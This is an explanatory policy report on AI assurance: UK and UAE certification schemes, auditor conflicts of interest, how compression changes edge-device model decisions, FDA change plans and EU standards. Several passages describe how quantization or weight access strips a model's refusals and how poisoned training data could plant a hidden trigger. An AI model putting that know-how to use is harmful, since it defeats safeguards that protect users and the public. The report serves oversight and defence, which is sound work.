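The British roadmap of September 2025 treats assurance as both a safeguard and an industry to develop. It values the industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and says it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of the market.

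The government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assessors. It could certify individual assessors, certify the methods they use, or rely on accreditation of their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Its plan did not include certifying AI products.

A consortium began work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for IT. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and work out what information they need from clients. Certification of individuals would come later, probably beginning with auditors.

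The plan also includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods of assessing highly capable AI. The first round was due to open in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a July entry in its policy database, lists the fund as active but names no projects. The fund equals about 1 per cent of the industry's estimated value in 2024, so it can pay for some useful prototypes but will not change the market by itself.

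At the end of November, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described delivery of the roadmap as well under way. TechUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it has an interest in reporting progress. But the paper also acknowledges that the pieces do not yet form a coherent system for essential services. TechUK wants infrastructure operators to make assurance part of their purchasing, keep monitoring systems after installation and reuse evidence from earlier assessments. Reuse would spare utilities from repeating the same model tests, but each would still have to test the agent in its own installation.

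Growth and rigour are in tension in the British strategy. An assessor who rejects many products serves the public but may lose clients, and approving nearly everything will help the industry reach its forecast. The code of ethics is meant to discourage such leniency, but it is voluntary and cannot force a developer to open its records.

### The UAE's national mark

The United Arab Emirates began by testing and certifying AI products. In May 2026, its Cyber Security Council announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab with the American networking company Cisco and the local firm Open Innovation AI. The lab tests models, agents and applications, and those that pass receive a national certification mark. It serves government bodies, infrastructure operators and private companies, and was already operating when it was announced, according to Open Innovation AI (2026).

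The tests cover six areas: model security, prompt injection and similar attacks, data leaks, supply-chain integrity, the risks of an agent's tools, and compliance with national rules. An Emirati utility could therefore submit a maintenance agent and learn whether it has the weakness the utility is worried about. A British utility could hire an assessor, but the roadmap includes no national mark for the product.

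The announcement gives no minimum scores for earning the UAE's mark and no expiry date, so the mark is hard to judge. The announcement also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for assessing models. This wording is loose at best, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations and a model cannot comply with it.

The lab's dependence on its partners' products is a bigger concern. Its automated tests use Cisco AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's security software, and both companies sell AI security to other customers. A developer could buy the same software, adjust its agent until the software detects no faults, and then apply for the mark. A weakness that both tools miss would also go unnoticed in every product the lab approves. The council could reduce these problems by adding secret tests and using a rival's tools as well.

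Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the lab to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands of agents per year". At 100,000 a year, it would have to finish one about every five minutes around the clock. Software can do that by testing many agents at once, but few agents could get the careful reading of transcripts that AISI does for its own capability tests. The mark is probably best understood as evidence that a product passed an automated scan for known weaknesses. That is useful, and a utility choosing a product this year would get more from it than from a British code of ethics.

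The council also develops the country's cyber security policies and governs the lab that tests products against them, roles that separate bodies usually hold. An outside accreditation body could check the lab's work without taking over the mark.

### When the company pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. An assessor knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, even if the fee for the current one is fixed. In AI, it may also lose access to the model.

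*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, in 2001 and Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020 as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. A common benchmark in other industries is that a client threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients of equal size to stay within the 10 per cent limit. There may not be that many, so the paper suggests a higher limit or auditors that also work outside frontier AI.

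A cap also misses many conflicts of interest. Enron's fees were far less than 10 per cent of its auditor Arthur Andersen's worldwide income, but they mattered greatly to the partners who handled the account. The paper's other safeguards apply to individuals. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditing and the industry should wait before working on their former employer or client.

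Paying auditors from another source would remove more of the problem. The paper requires this at level 3 and calls for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. A levy on developers, like the one that could fund state testing, would also work if the fund, not the developer, chose the auditor.

Outside assessors paid by a product's maker can still be better than the maker's own word, which is all that most AI products have. The paper attributes the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, is a more hopeful example, because manufacturers pay for its certification when buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. But a certifier's reputation suffers quickly if a kettle it approved catches fire, whereas a data leak by an AI agent may go undetected for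 months, so the agent's assessor has less reason to fear for its reputation.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

A developer can also get a favourable report without corrupting anyone. Suppose tests are imperfect and an unsafe product has a 20 per cent chance of passing with any one assessor. If the developer tries five assessors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves the product is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). The developer can then publish a favourable report and withhold the others.

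Standard contracts would make this harder by setting the access every assessor gets and the findings it must report. Publishing the terms may also improve audits that the client pays for, according to research the paper cites. Neither measure would reveal the four failed attempts unless assessors also had to register each job before starting it and record how it ended.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the United States created to supervise company auditors after Enron. This overseer could have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. In finance, requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results, but conflicts of interest have persisted under the US body.

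Strict assessors also need some protection. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report could bring a ruinous lawsuit against a small audit firm, so such a firm might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. A legislature would have to draft the protection carefully, or a person harmed by an approved product might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable.

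### What buyers think a certificate means

Even an honestly issued certificate can do harm if buyers read too much into it. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". Much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise considerably less. A utility's board could likewise read too much into an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and cancel its own test of the maintenance agent, leaving the utility less safe than it would have been without the certificate.

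The proposed remedy is a standard report that states the scope, the level of assurance and anything the auditor could not examine. This would help specialists, but the gap in finance has persisted despite many years of formal audit reports, so better wording will probably not be enough for everyone else. A government that requires a certificate should also say which tests the buyer still has to run.

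Certificates can also give false comfort if they stay valid after the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the certifier flag or downgrade it when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. If every small update suspended the certificate, buyers would soon ignore the suspensions, but a looser rule might let a developer replace the agent's model and keep the certificate.

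## Assurance for AI that runs on devices

The model in a phone, drone or factory controller is rarely identical to the one a laboratory tested. Engineers compress the original to fit the device and compile it for a particular chip. It then takes input from the device's own sensors, gets updates at irregular intervals and may run for months while its developer cannot monitor it. A good test result for the original is useful evidence about the device, but the device still needs its own testing.

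Edge AI runs and makes decisions on or near the device that produces the data, though many devices still depend on a distant server for updates. Suppose an electricity utility fits a small box to a transformer at each of its 400 substations. A model in the box reads the transformer's sensors and decides whether to call an engineer. Running the model there is useful because it keeps working when the network link fails. But staff visit most of these sites only a few times a year, so if a box started making mistakes, it could continue for a long time.

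### How rounding can change a decision

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Developers often release models with 16 bits for each weight, and quantization can reduce that to four. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

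A toy version of the substation model has three weights, 0.70, 0.34 and −0.26. It multiplies each by a sensor reading, adds the results and calls an engineer if the total is above zero. With readings of 1, 2 and 5, the original model gives:

(0.70 × 1) + (0.34 × 2) + (−0.26 × 5) = 0.08

Rounding to steps of 0.10 turns the weights into 0.70, 0.30 and −0.30:

(0.70 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (−0.30 × 5) = −0.20

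The original calls the engineer but the compressed copy does not, even though compression changed no weight by more than 0.04. The third reading caused most of the difference in the scores because it multiplied a small error in its weight by five. If that reading had been 2, the scores would have been 0.86 and 0.70, and both versions would have called the engineer.

In real models, too, compression mostly changes close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to prefer the better ones. In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 89 per cent of the changed decisions were close, meaning that the original margin was less than twice the typical error from compression.

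A worn sensor can have the same effect as rounding. If the third sensor reads 5.4 when the true value is 5, the uncompressed weights give a score of −0.02 and nobody calls the engineer. A laboratory that tested the model on clean recordings would not have seen this error.

### What compression does to real models

Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave small language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. In one, a drone is searching for survivors near an airport, with a strong crosswind, poor satellite positioning and 30 per cent of its battery in reserve. The researchers ran most of the models at both 16 and 4 bits. These are some of the results:

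| Model | Correct at 16 bits | Correct at 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.20% | 60.90% | +0.70 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.60% | 68.35% | −1.25 |
| Granite 4 H Micro | 56.50% | 55.15% | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.80% | 53.60% | −8.20 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 36.45% | 16.45% | −20.00 |

Llama's gain is so small that it could be due to chance. After compression, SmolLM2 scored well below the 25.3 per cent it would have got by always giving the most common answer. All five models went through the same kind of compression, so a buyer who knows only that a model has 4-bit weights cannot tell how much accuracy it has lost.

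Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When *The Vulnerability Window* tested a chat model as a judge of other models' answers, 4-bit compression changed 6.4 per cent of its choices but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because almost as many choices got worse as got better. Such changes would matter to a patient whose diagnosis changed, though they might not matter to a company that cares only about the average.

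#### Refusals and stereotypes

Compression can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests without noticeably worsening its writing. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Anyone who checked only quality would have approved all nine. In three formats that kept roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, refusals changed by less than 3 points.

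Language models did the judging in that study, and automatic judges make mistakes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines the effect of such mistakes on tests of eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. A program that looks for phrases typical of refusals recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, even after it had been corrected. The original version had missed every refusal in which one family of models used a curly apostrophe. After calibration against human judgements, the measured rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. Some of the alarming figures in this field are therefore probably too high, but a measurement error of this size could not explain a fall of 68 points. A second judge also left all nine of Kadadekar's worrying cases unchanged.

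The direction of the change is hard to predict too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models. Compression made one less safe in one test and another more cautious in a different test, while the third showed no clear change. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the result depended on how each weight was rounded. Two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently, so each needs to be compared with the original.

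Bias follows a similar pattern. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models on questions about people to which the right answer was always that nobody could tell. Of the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer from the uncompressed model, fewer than 1 per cent did so at 8 bits, 2 to 6 per cent at 4 bits and 6 to 21 per cent at 3 bits. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, was a poor warning of this change. At 4 bits it worsened least in Mistral-7B, the model that developed the most new stereotypes.

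#### The same file on two machines

Two computers can give different answers even when they run the same model file. Michelson and colleagues put the same compressed copy of LFM2 on a Mac and on a Qualcomm board of the kind a robot might carry. It scored 69.3 per cent on the Mac and 68.3 per cent on the board, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two machines gave different answers to 224 of 1,999 questions, about one in nine. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these and only the board on 59, while on the other 86 they gave different wrong answers. The researchers repeated 20 of the disagreements three times, and all 20 recurred. Each machine was consistent, but the two rounded intermediate results differently and used different software to run the model.

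The board was also about 12 times slower, and speed is part of safety for a device that has to react. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) found that one model ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another. It also found that the software used to run a model can change the model's accuracy, so it recommends scoring the exact version that each phone will use.

Makers of specialised chips publish recipes for optimising AI models to run on them, and these often trade accuracy for speed. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three vision models on four such chips in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*. Compared with a minimal conversion, the full recipe made the whole process faster in all 12 cases but reduced accuracy in eight. On the Hailo-8 chip, an object detector scored 45.2 out of 100 at full precision, 41.7 after minimal conversion and 39.2 with the maker's recipe.

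A model can give the same results on different hardware. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared models across several hardware platforms and found discrepancies in 0.4 per cent of models on Intel hardware and 14.1 per cent on a Mac. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), a small quantized image classifier gave identical outputs for 1,000 images on four boards. When the researchers ran the full-precision version through other software, every output changed slightly, but no image got a different label. A regulator could reasonably accept a short comparison for a simple classifier like this and require a longer one for a language model.

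### Assurance before installation

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued guidance on edge AI that took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers most of what the utility should do, though not quite in the order the utility would follow.

The utility first has to find its edge AI, including features that suppliers have built into ordinary equipment. For each system it records what the system decides alone, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails and what takes over. It then gives each system a risk tier. The Canadian tiers are safety-critical, business-critical and operational. The substation box belongs in the safety-critical tier if the utility has cut back routine inspections because it trusts the box, since a missed warning could then end in a fire. Otherwise the box looks operational, because it only calls an engineer.

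The next item is a bill of materials, a list of what the box contains. The software part names each library and its version, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, the utility knows which boxes to repair. The Canadian guidance also calls for the inventory to include datasets and, where possible, for a model bill of materials that records the origin and version of each AI component. For a compressed model, the list should also name the compression method, the compiler and the data engineers used to set the rounding, because changing any of these could change the box's decisions.

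Then the utility, or a laboratory it hires, tests the finished box. The most informative test runs the same recordings through the original model and the box and counts the decisions that differ. It should include plenty of close cases, because most of the changes will be there. Even a low rate adds up across a fleet. If compression changes one decision in 1,000 and each of the 400 boxes makes one a minute, the number of changed decisions each day is:

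400 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 576

Many of these will be harmless, such as a call that comes a minute late. An engineer should still examine a sample, starting with the missed warnings. The test also needs to be timed and run with real sensors at realistic temperatures. The Canadian guidance calls for trials under abnormal and hostile conditions but not for a comparison of the compressed model with the original, which is a serious omission given how often the two differ.

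Some models will fail on a device before anyone can score them. Michelson and colleagues could get only one of their four most promising models to answer questions on the Qualcomm board. That model gave the same answers as on the Mac to 97 of 100 questions, but its confidence score for an option differed by as much as 17 percentage points. If a utility set its device to act only above 50 per cent confidence, the device could behave differently from the Mac even when their answers matched.

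When a device passes its tests, the supplier digitally signs the exact model file on it. The device can then check that nobody has altered the file since, and refuse to load it if the check fails. A signature on the original model would not cover this file, because compression produces a new one. A valid signature is evidence of who approved the model, but it does not show that the model is good.

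An intruder who opens the box might replace the software that checks signatures. *Attestation* guards against this. A protected chip measures the software as the box starts up and sends the utility a signed record, which the utility compares with the version it approved. The Canadian guidance suggests that a device should receive its network credentials only after it passes this check in higher-risk settings. A tampered box would then have no access to the rest of the network, although it could still give wrong answers on site.

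### Assurance in the field

Conditions at a substation drift away from those in the test as sensors age, loads grow and new equipment, such as a fan beside the transformer, adds noise. The Canadian guidance advises operators to record the frequency, confidence and speed of a device's decisions, and to store these records whenever the connection fails. The utility can then compare each device with its own past records and with similar devices elsewhere.

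These records will show that something has changed, but usually not whether the box is wrong. More calls during a heatwave, for example, may be correct. The utility therefore has to inspect some transformers that the box reports as healthy, since it will otherwise learn about missed faults only when equipment breaks. For 400 sites, ten such inspections a month would be affordable and would eventually reveal a common fault, though a rare one could go undetected for years.

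For this reason, the most important protection does not use AI. Under the Canadian guidance, operators should work out the worst result of an AI failure at each point where the system touches physical equipment, and add independent controls such as emergency stops or valves that spring shut. At the substation, a simple thermal switch can disconnect the transformer at a fixed temperature, whatever the model's output. Engineers can test the switch with a heater and a thermometer, which is far easier than proving that a neural network never misses a fault. However, a false trip may black out a hospital, and the switch protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw.

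For each update, the utility should rerun its comparison on the new version, install that version on a few boxes, watch them for a while and keep the old version ready. Some boxes will be offline and miss the update, so the fleet may run three versions at once, and the inventory has to show which version each box is running. The utility should take the same steps for a new driver or compiler, because Michelson and colleagues' results suggest that the same weights may then give different answers.

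### Rules a manufacturer must follow

The guidance is advice and does not itself require Canadian operators to do any of this. It is a self-described baseline, with no inspector and no penalty. A utility can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Otherwise, the binding duties for AI in devices come mostly from product law, which applies to manufacturers and predates the current interest in AI.

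#### The FDA's change plans

American medical device law deals with updates more directly than most laws do. A manufacturer must generally go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant but is awkward for software that improves whenever its maker trains it on more data. The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from under 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

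The remedy is a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; the methods for developing and testing them, with the results they must achieve; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

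One of the agency's hypothetical examples is close to the substation problem. A program analyses pictures of skin lesions to help a doctor with a diagnosis, and its maker has validated it with one particular camera. The maker wants to offer it on phones and tablets. Its plan sets a minimum specification for the camera and a minimum performance for the program. The possible outcomes are:

- Two new phones meet the specification, and the program performs as well on them as before. The maker updates the label, tells users and keeps a record.
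- The maker wants to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan did not mention. It needs a new submission.
- The maker wants to offer the program directly to patients. It needs a new submission, because patients bring risks that nobody assessed.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow the law behind it. A device that departs from its authorised plan generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. In effect, the manufacturer drafts a set of binding rules for one product, and the FDA can refuse them.

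Equal average performance would not satisfy everyone, since an updated program can keep its score while changing its answer for many individual patients. The FDA suggests that a manufacturer's plan address whether it will rerun old patient data through the new version and tell people if their results would have been meaningfully different. It also suggests covering how the manufacturer will monitor each update and when it would restore the previous version. These questions are better than those in most AI rules, though the agency only recommends that manufacturers answer them.

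At least one manufacturer has used such a plan for a substantial update. Its software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers kept the test data locked and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

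Change plans are still unusual. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA issued its final guidance only that December, so the share may differ in later years. An August 2025 version of the guidance recommends the same three parts. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has since issued its own guidance on change plans for software. That guidance could spare manufacturers from writing a different plan for each country.

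A plan works best when the manufacturer can name the change in advance and measure the result. It is much less suitable for a chatbot that answers any medical question, because nobody can list the ways a new version might differ. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on devices with generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. A plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a phone company changes how its camera sharpens pictures, the lesion program receives different images even though its maker has changed nothing. Monitoring has to catch this drift in the data, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses plans for detecting it.

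#### Machinery and cyber security in the EU

Two European laws cover much of the other equipment that might contain AI. The Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027, covers products such as industrial robots. If a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, the manufacturer must involve an outside assessor. This would apply, for example, to a robot arm that learns to recognise people and stops when one comes near. Lawyers can argue over whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If it does not, the manufacturer would save the cost of the outside assessment.

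The regulation also treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer. This applies to digital changes that the original manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. A factory that replaced the robot's vision model with a more heavily compressed one could therefore take on all the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. As with an FDA plan, planned changes are easier to make than unplanned ones, but here no regulator agrees to the list of planned changes beforehand.

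The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, and would normally include the substation box. Its main duties start in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess security risks, draw up a software bill of materials that lists at least the main components, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The act does not cover medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, or products made only for defence.

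| | Who has to act | Is it binding? | What calls for a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian edge AI guidance | Organisations that build or run edge AI | No | New AI features and changes to the system |
| US medical device law | The manufacturer | Yes | A significant change outside the agreed plan |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, or whoever substantially modifies the machine | Yes | An unplanned change that adds a hazard or raises a risk |
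| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | Yes | A change that affects security or the product's purpose |

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to count how many of a model's decisions change when it is compressed. The Cyber Resilience Act covers protection against attackers, but a device that nobody has hacked can still miss a failing transformer. The bill of materials that the Act requires covers software and need not identify the model's training data. The Machinery Regulation comes closer, because an assessor who examines a safety function ought to test the version of the model installed in the machine. Whether assessors will ask for a comparison with the original model is likely to depend on technical standards.

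### Defence and models of unknown origin

This problem is hardest for armed forces, because an enemy may try to corrupt the model, capture the device or jam its connection. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but this will help only if the assessors test the version that soldiers carry.

That version is usually derived from a base model that another company trained. Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, argues that buyers know too little about these base models and that no single standard requires suppliers to document them for defence purchases. The paper comes from Latent AI, which adapts models for devices and so has a commercial interest in making the problem look urgent, and it relies partly on interviews with the company's own staff. But some of its evidence is easy to check. Microsoft names the dataset of 126 million images used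 to train its vision model Florence-2, but says little about where the images came from. Google's OWLv2, which finds objects from a written description, builds on OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, and nobody has fully accounted for them.

This matters because an attacker can plant material in public data. Tzoumas cites a research estimate that controlling 0.01 per cent of one large image collection would have cost about $60. The estimate does not show that anyone has corrupted Florence-2 or OWLv2. A planted fault might make a drone ignore vehicles with a certain marking, and ordinary tests would miss it unless a tester happened to use that marking.

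Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Tzoumas that companies on Project Maven, an earlier programme for analysing drone video, had to let the US government look inside their systems. The government also supplied the data that made their algorithms useful. He said it now has little insight into the training data or weights of today's large models.

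A bill of materials can record only what a supplier knows about a model. Undocumented training data cannot be recovered from the finished model, which does not contain it in readable form. Defence buyers can refuse base models without a documented history, but this would exclude many of the best. They can train their own, at great expense. Or they can accept an undocumented model for low-risk work, such as sorting maintenance photographs, and keep it away from weapons. The last option seems the most sensible for now. Documentation would not rule out tampering anyway, since an attacker can poison a dataset of known origin.

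Some of the usual safeguards are also dangerous in the field. A device that reports its state to headquarters has to transmit, and an enemy can locate the source of the signal without being able to read it. Military devices therefore need to check signatures and fall back to a safe state without outside help, and to store their records until they return. Engineers must decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link should land, go home or keep circling, although each option could be wrong in some situations.

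### An open model on a private laptop

All of these arrangements depend on some organisation being responsible for the device. When someone downloads an open-weight model to a laptop at home, nobody inventories it, assigns it a risk tier, monitors it or can make its owner install an update. The copy is probably a 4-bit version that a stranger made with a single command, and that person may never have checked whether it still refuses the requests that the original refused.

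Safety training offers little protection against an owner who wants to misuse the model because, as Kaya points out, anyone who holds the weights can remove that training directly. Signatures don't help either, since they only protect an owner from tampering by other people.

The law places few limits on such a person until they do harm. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its duties on users. Fraud and hacking are crimes whichever tool the criminal uses, but the police normally learn of them afterwards. A government could require laptops to report which models they run, but that would mean monitoring millions of people who use local models for ordinary reasons, such as keeping medical questions private or working without an internet connection. A determined criminal could also avoid this monitoring by using an old computer.

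Rules can more easily reach the people who supply the model. Websites that host compressed copies could ask each uploader to name the original model and the compression method, and to show how the copy's refusals compare with the original's. This would help honest users, who are the large majority. It would also take few resources, since Kadadekar, an independent researcher, was able to compare 51 versions. A host could also remove a copy found to be dangerous, but this would not delete it from laptops that already had it.

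Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer should test a model before release on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, and should also test the compressed versions that people will run. A model that can plan a cyber attack when it runs on servers may lose that ability when it is compressed to fit on a laptop, just as Qwen2.5 3B lost 8 points on the drone questions. But the developer would have to measure the loss for each model, and the result would hold only for the laptops and compression methods available at the time. Open models keep catching up with closed ones, so a small model released two years later may be able to plan the attack that the compressed one could not.

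## Keeping ethical guidelines and technical standards current

More than 40 governments have endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which date from 2019 and were revised in 2024. The principles call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, but a manufacturer cannot test a product against the word "robust". Someone has to define a measurement and a pass mark for robustness, and keep both up to date as AI changes. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to do this for high-risk AI. By December 2026 they had produced one standard with legal effect, which covers how a company manages quality and does not specify how robust its products must be.

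### From "robust" to a pass mark

The OECD considers an AI system robust if it works properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Podestà applies this idea to edge devices in *Toward a tailored approach for privacy, trustworthiness in Edge AI*, noting that users need to know that a change in the surroundings will not spoil the model's results. She adds that edge AI developers have had to adapt general frameworks such as the OECD's because they lacked guidelines written for devices. Canada's July 2026 guidance fills part of that gap.

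The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. This is more precise than the principle. It still doesn't tell the maker of the substation box how many failing transformers the box may miss. Someone has to fill in the rest, perhaps like this:

| Layer | For the substation box | What makes it out of date | Rough lifetime |
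|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | It should work in adverse conditions | A change in what people want from AI | Decades |
| Requirement | It must detect a failing transformer even if one sensor reads up to 10 per cent wrong | A new use for the box | 5 to 10 years |
| Metric | The share of failing transformers it misses | A problem the metric ignores, such as false alarms | 3 to 5 years |
| Test set | 1,000 recordings of failing transformers, with sensor errors added | New equipment, or a developer who trains on the recordings | 1 to 5 years |
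| Pass mark | At most four misses | Better products, or a change in the cost of a miss | 1 to 3 years |

The lifetimes are guesses for a fairly stable technology. A set of poisoned emails for testing an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails would age much faster, because attackers, unlike worn sensors, adapt. It might be useless within months. The requirement it tests, that no outsider can use the agent to open the breakers, could stay unchanged for as long as the breakers are in use.

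To be 95 per cent confident that a box's true miss rate is below 1 per cent, the utility can allow only four misses in 1,000 recordings, assuming that the recordings are independent. A box that missed ten, or 1 per cent, could have a true miss rate as high as 1.7 per cent. The maker could fairly object that a box with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would fail this test about 56 per cent of the time. With 5,000 recordings and a limit of 38 misses, the utility would have the same confidence, and that box would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. The choice of 1 per cent as the limit depends on the cost of a fire and the number of inspections the utility can afford, and can't be settled by statistics alone.

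Recordings also leave gaps. A draft standard hosted by BSI, Britain's standards body, cautions that a neural network's performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others, and that there are usually too many inputs to test them all. Formal methods can sometimes close the gap with a proof. The toy version of the substation model, for example, scored 0.08 when its third sensor read 5, and it calls an engineer whenever the score is above zero. Each extra unit on that sensor lowers the score by 0.26, so if the other readings stay the same, the model will call for any third reading below:

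5 + (0.08 ÷ 0.26) ≈ 5.31

Such a proof covers every reading in the range, including those nobody tried. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a draft European version of an international standard, explains how to choose and apply these proofs, but somebody else still has to decide how large an error the box must tolerate. Such proofs are mostly infeasible for large language models, so pass marks for these models have to rely on samples.

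### How a consensus standard is made

Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of Europe's technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and a joint committee called JTC 21 handles AI. A standard that supports an EU law normally goes through these steps:

1. The European Commission requests a standard on a particular topic.
2. A working group writes a draft and sends it to national experts for comments.
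3. The draft goes to an enquiry, in which the national bodies collect wider comments and vote.
4. The committee works through the comments and revises the text.
5. The members hold a formal vote.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
7. The Commission checks that it reflects the law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law only after the last step. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses.

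Each round takes months, and countries have good reason to argue in every one. National bodies must adopt the finished text unchanged, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), so a country that dislikes a clause has to object during the drafting. The work also needs specialists, who usually have other jobs. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standards work, advertised for people to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. When a working draft on trustworthy AI went out on 12 November 2024, national experts had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

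The committee also had to write standards for an unfinished law. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (December 2022) listed robustness among its topics more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent the formal request in May 2023 and had to update it in June 2025, after the law's final text was known.

### The European delay

The request covered ten topics and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and the European Parliament notes that they also missed an extended deadline in August 2025. These are the dates for some of the standards:

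| Standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | September 2025 | October 2025 | Published, with legal effect since October 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | February 2025 | May 2026 | Draft |
| Cyber security (prEN 18282) | August 2025 | May 2026 | Draft, with publication expected in January 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Not known | May 2026 | Draft |

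The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The dates for logging and cyber security come from the public listings for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282*.

The finished standard, EN 18286, specifies how organisations that provide AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "fundamental step" towards compliance. The standard applies to every sector and, like the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, concerns the organisation more than the product. The maker of the substation box could follow it fully and still not know how many misses the robustness requirement allows.

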